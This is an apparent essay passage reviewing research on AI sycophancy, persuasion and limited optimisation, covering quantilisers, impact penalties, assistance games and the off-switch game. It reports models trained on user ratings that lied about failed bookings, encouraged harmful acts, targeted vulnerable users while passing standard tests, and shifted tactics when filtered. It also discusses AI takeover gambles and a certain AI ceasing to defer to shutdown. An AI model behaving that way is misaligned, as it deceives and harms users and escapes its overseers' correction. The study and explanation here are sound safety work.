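OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. In the last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

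Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a "preference model" to predict the choices of paid raters. Developers can also collect free ratings from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the product. Neither method shows whether people liked an answer because it helped them or because it flattered them.

A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can therefore reverse what the model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If ratings make up a fraction *w* of the reward and accuracy makes up the rest, the honest answer earns 8 − 4*w* and the flattering one 5 + 4*w*. Training favours the honest answer when *w* is below 3/8 and the flattering one when it is above.

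Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

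OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the users and went ahead. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on much the same measure as the training, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on both.

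OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, and block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when user trials went well. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

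### Where further training can lead

OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that we can't tell from it what more training on approval would have done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The original version of this model also played the users and, in all but one setting, rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

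| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with a therapist-like chatbot | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or suggest not going |
| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it, since the simulation made this a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that the user would try it |
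| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the model seldom behaved badly, though it gave some poor advice and tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour then emerged in all four settings within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times as large.

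The advice setting is closest to the problem of influenceable preferences that Micah Carroll, one of the lead researchers, had analysed in the earlier work on Bob and the conspiracy theories. There, the model earns better ratings later by changing what the user does now, whereas in the therapy setting it only has to exploit a wish the user already has.

Most people who ask a therapist for help presumably do not reward encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly preferred sound advice. A small minority, whom the prompts described as gullible or overdependent, rewarded harmful replies. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. It could give opposite answers to the same request when only the description of the user's character changed. It also learned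 to do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

Such a model is hard to detect. If it behaves well with 98 of every 100 users, its behavior toward the other two will barely change a test score averaged over all of them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe conduct did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by casting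 doubt on the weather in New York. Bostrom's imaginary AI likewise switched methods when its designers forbade it to touch people's faces.

These experiments cannot show how often real feedback would produce such behaviour, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. They admit that the advice setting is especially unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a few real people reward harmful answers, since a model can learn during training to identify those people. That seems fair, and evidence from real users suggests that such people exist.

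### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 11 models took the user's side. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

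The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments with 1,605 Americans, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done.

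| Effect of supportive replies, compared with critical ones | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. Yet people rated the quality of the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher and were more willing to use the same source again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

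The size of these effects is harder to interpret than their direction. The study had no neutral comparison group, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them more certain. All the participants were in the United States, and most of the measures covered what people intended to do.

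In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and to protect users' privacy the team used Claude models to classify the conversations. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

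Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. In some of the cases found, Claude told people that they were right about an elaborate plot against them, or that they were prophets. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

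These figures are for conversations that might do harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that people had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second group included people who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly. But the classifier makes mistakes, and the researchers say their estimates are not precise.

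Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share was also above average when users had adopted a distorted belief, but below average when they had acted against their values, often because they regretted what they had done.

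This is a serious weakness in user approval as a measure, because ratings can reflect only the harm that users notice. Someone who now believes in a plot against them may be grateful to the AI that confirmed that belief. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, except that the AI being rated helped to create the user's satisfaction.

Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in who chose to leave ratings, or in how much those people were willing to confide.

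A preference model may be a safer guide than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over somebody's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favour such replies as users apparently did. But it did not reliably steer Claude away from them.

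### How far an AI can change people's minds

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, but to impose happiness without force, a machine would have to persuade people who objected. An example is the machine with ten people and a budget of 100, which got their consent before altering them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters who returned after hours of practice against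 the AI that had beaten them still moved opinion 4.1 points less than it did. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. They gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

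The advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information an AI can supply. The AI systems replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

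So these systems did not need the deep understanding of human weakness that people might expect of a superintelligence to persuade people. That is partly reassuring, because developers could reduce the advantage by making replies shorter and slower. It is also worrying, because a machine could persuade people without understanding them especially well or being especially truthful.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision some months later. All the participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and persuading someone about a policy is very different from persuading them to accept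 brain surgery. A system that talks to the same person every day might have a more lasting influence, but these experiments did not test that.

### How close this comes to imposed happiness

The studies provide good evidence for one part of the humanoid scenario, which is that a system can win people's approval by swaying their judgement instead of serving their interests. Asking those people whether they are satisfied may not reveal this.

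But users may approve of responses that later make them unhappy. A traveller whose assistant falsely claims to have booked a flight will be pleased only until she reaches the airport. Someone whose chatbot takes their side in a quarrel may feel vindicated but lose a friend. The humanoids at least leave Sledge content, while training on ratings doesn't reward a model for how the user feels after giving the rating.

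In most of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, people asked for the verdict or script that Claude gave them, and they could have stopped at any time. Deferring to an adviser can be a reasonable choice, but it is less clearly a free choice for people in a crisis, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Even so, the humanoids operate on people who refuse and leave no one able to stop them, whereas OpenAI was able to withdraw its model within days.

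Some of the reasoning that Williams and colleagues recorded sounds like a humanoid's. When they let a model from the therapy experiment write out its thoughts before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. But this is weak evidence of a benevolent plan, because the model's training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings rather than wellbeing. The researchers call it motivated reasoning, in which a model justifies whatever training has rewarded, and they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

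None of the studies found a plan to make people happy that lasted from one conversation to the next. Most training on ratings does little to encourage such a plan, because each reward depends on a short exchange. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could change this. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but Carroll and colleagues' result about changing preferences implies that a system planning over months could also gain by making people easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve.

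## Limiting how far a goal is pursued

The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would have left people better off if it had stopped once it had used up their spare attention. Researchers have proposed several ways to build this kind of restraint into a system, so that a flawed objective does less damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the general idea "limited optimization" and recommends it as a complement to better oversight, because a limited system might avoid harm even if its developers failed to notice bad behaviour during training. Designers could have a system accept a good-enough result, choose at random among good plans, or balance several goals, or they could penalize it for the changes it causes.

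### Accepting a good-enough result

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for aiming for an acceptable level instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that a satisficer behaves differently once it reaches the acceptable range, whereas a maximiser has no such range. A satisficer that needed a 99% chance of having made a million paperclips would stop at 99.9%, but a maximiser with the same target would build extra inspection lines.

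But the threshold does not rule out extreme plans. Seizing a steelworks might raise the chance to 99.99%, and a satisficer would find that plan just as acceptable as making the clips and stopping. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans, or on its rule for picking among acceptable ones. If it considers ordinary plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it will usually be harmless, but mostly because of the search order.

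The threshold can also be too high. In simulations from the same 2026 paper, a system using a simple satisficing rule to choose repeatedly between uncertain options never settled on one when its acceptable level was too high. A machine that had to make more clips than its factory could produce would similarly keep looking for other methods, which might include using other people's factories.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If the satisficer's goal is to make at least a million paperclips, writing a program that makes them without limit is an acceptable plan, because the program is very likely to make that many. The limit on the satisficer's goal would not apply to the program.

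*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes agents that aim for a range of expected results, with a lower and an upper limit. Before each action, the agent shifts the range to fit what that action can still achieve, and narrows it if necessary. An agent aiming for between one and two million paperclips would reject a plan it expected to yield a billion. It could still accept a plan to make 1.5 million from stolen steel, because the range limits only the number of clips.

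### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser as a safer alternative. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution. Then it picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

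If D(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, the quantiliser's probability of choosing it satisfies

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm from anything the objective leaves out grows by at most the same factor. Suppose a catastrophic plan scores highest on the machine's objective and has a one-in-a-thousand chance under ordinary behaviour. A maximiser always picks it, while a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 picks it at most 1% of the time.

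Suppose also that the catastrophic plan scores 100 and the other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The catastrophe does people 1,000 points of harm, which the objective doesn't count.

| *q* | Chance of catastrophe | Average score on the objective | Average after counting the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary behaviour) | 0.1% | 50 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 75 | 73 |
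| 0.1 | 1% | 95 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.001 or less | 100% | 100 | −900 |

Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the score at a modest risk. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds less than five points and makes the catastrophe ten times as likely. Designers who could see only the score would have a reason to keep lowering *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this, describing *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance until a "(possibly sudden) failure".

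Taylor proved that no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization if designers know only that ordinary behaviour has limited expected harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, varied that assumption and found that the result holds if what the objective leaves out can make an outcome much worse but not much better. If the omissions could do unlimited good but only limited harm, either copying people or maximising the objective has a better guarantee. If they could do unlimited good or harm, only copying people has any guarantee.

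Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games, using human play as the base distribution. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on the true score in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the robot game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

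Language models allow a similar test. A developer can sample *n* answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. No answer becomes more than *n* times as likely as before, so this resembles quantilisation with *q* = 1/*n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which the true reward eventually fell as *n* grew. A softer rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, avoided the fall when the researchers chose its setting well. In one artificial test, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, but the softer rule still raised the true reward by about 10% once *n* reached roughly 50.

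The results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With 75 candidate actions, no single setting of the softer rule was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

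### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. If ordinary behaviour led to the catastrophic plan 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could choose it half the time. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly when they make many successive choices. At a 1% risk per choice, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 independent choices is about 63%, compared with about 10% for ordinary behaviour. Designers could apply the limit to a whole course of action instead of to each step, as Carey does in analysing the games, but they would then need a base distribution over whole courses of action.

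Nobody can write down the probability of everything a careful person might do, so in practice the base distribution would probably come from a model trained to predict people. Developers already use such models as a restraint, often training a language model with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty would not reliably control an advanced system. A predictor cannot be certain how a trusted person would act in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take. A capable system could exploit those mistakes while incurring only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a language model, though they consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure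 exactly.

The size of the scoring errors matters too. Suppose a model gives ordinary answers except for one in 1,000, which is nonsense that a faulty reward model scores at a million. The model's average score rises by about 1,000, although its behaviour has hardly changed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when extremely large errors are common enough, a model can earn an enormous reward in this way without becoming more useful. Capping the reward prevents this.

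A quantiliser, like a satisficer, might build a maximiser. MIRI points out that it will rarely do so if the base distribution gives this a very low probability, since the limit of D(*a*)/*q* applies to every action. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep this restraint when it improves itself or builds new agents. If its base distribution were drawn from the actions of AI engineers, who often build systems that optimise something, the probability of building a maximiser might not be so low.

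### Balancing several goals

A designer can also change the objective so that extreme results score badly. Suppose a machine divides land between paperclip factories (*c*) and forest (*f*), and people care somewhat more about paperclips than forest.

| Objective | Best use of 100 units of land | Best use of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.6*c* + 0.4*f* | 100 for factories, none for forest | 1,000 for factories, none for forest |
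| Concave: 0.6√*c* + 0.4√*f* | 69 for factories, 31 for forest | 692 for factories, 308 for forest |
| Homeostatic: −(*c* − 60)² − (*f* − 40)² | 60 for factories, 40 for forest | 60 for factories, 40 for forest, 900 unused |

Under the weighted sum, a unit of land always adds 0.6 as a factory and 0.4 as forest, so the machine clears every tree even though the objective includes forest. Adding more goals is not enough to prevent this. A concave objective gives each goal diminishing returns, so the machine keeps some of both, but more land would still always raise its score. A homeostatic objective sets a target for each quantity and penalises going above or below it, much as a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. A machine that has reached both targets has no direct use for more land, though it might still post guards and build fences to prevent any change.

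Neither design protects anything the objective omits. If people value rivers but the objective has no term for them, the machine can drain the rivers for either purpose. A trained system may also fail to follow a balanced objective. In BioBlue, the models let one quantity rise far above its target despite the penalty.

### Diminishing returns on resources

Designers could give an AI diminishing returns on resources in general, whatever its final goal turns out to be. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this as a way to make deals with misaligned AIs. Its main example is an AI that values a wealth of *w* dollars at

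*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This AI would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. The value it places on resources never reaches 1, so a 50% chance of taking over the universe is worth less than 0.5 to it. Suppose the AI believes that a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promise of about $394 would then make cooperation the better choice. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would demand more than half the universe, even if it were certain that people would pay.

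The ceiling makes this safer than the logarithm in the earlier takeover example, where a large enough prize could justify a gamble at almost any odds. But the deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so no payment is enough if it is almost certain of winning. Forethought expects the method to work mainly on earlier AIs that are less sure of themselves, and hopes those AIs could help align later ones. An AI that is too risk-averse might also prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

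Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil this attitude in four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if it were always reading that description. On the standard test, the two Gemma models became about as risk-averse as models that were given the description to read, but the Qwen models improved much less. The best Qwen versions did well when the questions were in a different format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also came to favour short-term rewards more. The choices were hypothetical, so the study does not show how the models would treat real money or a real chance to escape control.

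Without such training, models may be moving the other way. In Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, researchers at Rethink Priorities offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens on average, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral on their scale. They found that newer models increasingly choose the option with the highest expected value and often ignore what the numbers represent. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, being more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. The researchers acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own, but the trend gives little reason to expect restraint to appear by itself as models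 improve.

### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty lowers a plan's score according to how much it changes the world. Some versions charge for any large change, and others for making it impossible to return to an earlier state. Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, charges for changes in what the agent would be able to achieve. In the notation of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the score for taking action *a* in state *s* is

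R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

R is the ordinary reward, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* from then on if it tried. The number λ scales the penalty. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent incurs it for acquiring power even if it breaks nothing.

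Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the machine could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Making paperclips as usual earns a reward of 10 and raises each of these scores to 11. Seizing a steelworks earns 50 but raises each score to 40, because a steelworks helps with almost any goal. The penalty is λ times the proportional change in the scores, which is 0.1λ for ordinary work and 3λ for the seizure. If λ is 20, the reward minus the penalty is 8 for ordinary work and −10 for the seizure. If λ is 10, the results are 9 and 20, so the machine seizes the steelworks.

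In the small simulated environments of the 2019 paper, agents with this penalty earned their reward and avoided side effects that nobody had listed in advance, even when the auxiliary goals were random. But Overman and Bayati point out that designers must calculate all the Q values, and that the method offers no principled way to choose λ and guarantees no particular level of safety. In their own version, other AI models can supply the scores, and λ rises after each observed harm and falls otherwise. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of harm stayed close to the chosen target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this approach is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong.

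The penalty also has a loophole, because it is zero for any action that leaves every auxiliary score unchanged. A machine could poison a lake without penalty if none of its auxiliary goals depended on the lake. Raising λ wouldn't help, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

### What a limited machine would do to ten people

These methods were mostly designed with runaway machines in mind, and they offer less protection against imposed happiness. In the earlier example, ten people were each at 6 on a 10-point scale, and the machine had a budget of 100. Improving a person's circumstances cost 10 for each point gained, while altering a person cost 5 and raised them to 10, so a maximiser altered all ten.

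A satisficer that needed a total of 70 could spend the whole budget on better circumstances, or it could spend 15 to alter three people, which would bring the total to 72. If it chose the cheapest acceptable plan, it would alter the three people. If the designers set the threshold at 75, better circumstances alone would not be enough, and it would have to alter at least two people.

A homeostatic machine that aimed for everyone's happiness to be exactly 7 would do better. It could reach the target by improving everyone's circumstances, and surgery would overshoot it by 3 points. But if a mild drug in the water also raised everyone to 7, the machine would have no reason to prefer improving their circumstances. Designers could add a separate target for freedom if they could measure it.

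A quantiliser would almost never choose forced brain surgery, because very few people perform it. It guards less well against milder interference that people already practise. Suppose that in care homes, 5% of the ordinary ways to keep residents content involve sedating them without asking, and that these score highest on a measure of contentment. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 would choose one of them half the time. Flattery and emotional pressure are presumably even more common.

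An impact penalty based on reversibility would discourage permanent surgery, though not necessarily a drug that wears off. Attainable utility preservation would protect some people more than others. Operating on Sledge, who was trying to shut the humanoids down, would greatly increase what they could achieve, so the penalty would be high. Operating on a lonely man with no influence over them might change none of their auxiliary scores and so carry no penalty. Designers could try to protect him by making the penalty also track his ability to make his own choices. Overman and Bayati gave one of the five AI overseers in their text games the job of guarding autonomy. But someone then has to decide what counts as a person's own choice, which is hard when the machine can change what people choose.

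## Learning what people want and leaving them the choice

A quantiliser or an impact penalty limits the damage a bad objective can do but doesn't change the objective. Value learning is an attempt to fix the objective itself. Designers have the system infer what people want by looking at evidence such as their choices, words and complaints, instead of giving it a fixed quantity to increase. Such a system would have a reason to pay attention when Underhill says he would rather run his own business, because his protest is evidence about its goal.

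### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described the standard model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on θ, a variable that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot only assigns a probability to each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches her. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

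In the worked example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects people to make whatever they like best learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets only 1, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. People in an assistance game therefore have a reason to teach the robot, and a robot that assumes they are just making whatever they like best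 may misread them.

The robot's reward depends on what the person really wants (θ), not on its own estimate of θ, so it gains nothing by tampering with the evidence. Forcing her to make staples would not make staples any more valuable to her. A system trained to collect thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, does gain when it wins a rating by flattery. But no developer can connect a real machine directly to θ. The machine has only the evidence and whatever assumptions its designers gave it for interpreting that evidence.

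Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the robot has to allow for every goal the person might have. Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, often unrealistic ones such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a method that robots can compute as they act, which is exact when a single step can settle what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient ways for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour over many rounds. These papers make progress on the computation, but they leave open whether the designers' assumptions about people are right.

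### Reading a written objective as evidence

People will probably keep writing objectives down, if only because demonstrating everything would take too long. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written objective as one more piece of evidence of what people want. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes an objective that works well on maps of grass and dirt. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If he follows the objective literally, he may drive into the lava.

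Rob should instead work out which true goals would have led Alice to write what she wrote, given the maps she had in mind. The paper's model assumes that

P(written objective | true goal) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward on the training maps)

The expected reward is what a robot following the written objective would earn under the true goal, and β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. No training map contained lava, so a goal that forbids it and one that ignores it fit the evidence equally well. Rob therefore can't infer from Alice's silence about lava whether she minds it.

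Rob still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves four steps, each step loses him 1 point, and he considers it equally likely that crossing is worth 5, 0 or −5 points. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut to save the 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had Rob plan for the worst goal he considered possible. Under that goal, crossing would lose 5 points and save only 4, so he goes round.

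In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the objective literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into types Alice knew about, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

This method deals well with some of the perverse instantiations in earlier sections. Somebody who asks a machine for happiness probably has in mind better housing, medicine and company. Electrodes in the brain are like the lava, because the request gives no evidence that people would welcome them. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Rob is cautious about everything unfamiliar, he would also avoid a giant pot of gold if he had never seen one. They expect that he will need to ask Alice follow-up questions, which would serve the same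 purpose as updating an incomplete objective. The method also works only if at least one of the goals Rob considers is close to Alice's true goal.

### The off-switch case

Uncertainty about a goal can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action that may help or harm a person, and only she knows how good the action is for her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

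Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Being switched off stopped Omohundro's chess robot from playing, but this robot's expected value is higher with the switch because she can use it to prevent harm.

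If the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

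More generally, if *p* is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better than acting when *e* is below 1 − *p*, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring beats acting if her error rate is below |
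|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

The paper models people as erring mostly when little is at stake, which is more favorable to them than a fixed error rate. Even so, a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer to her only if it also believes she never errs.

### When the machine becomes certain

A machine that is good at value learning should become more confident as it learns, and so have less reason to defer to people. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about MIRI's dispute with Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has some reason to consult people because it is unsure which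 colour that is, but nothing they could tell it about colours would persuade it to stop making paperclips.

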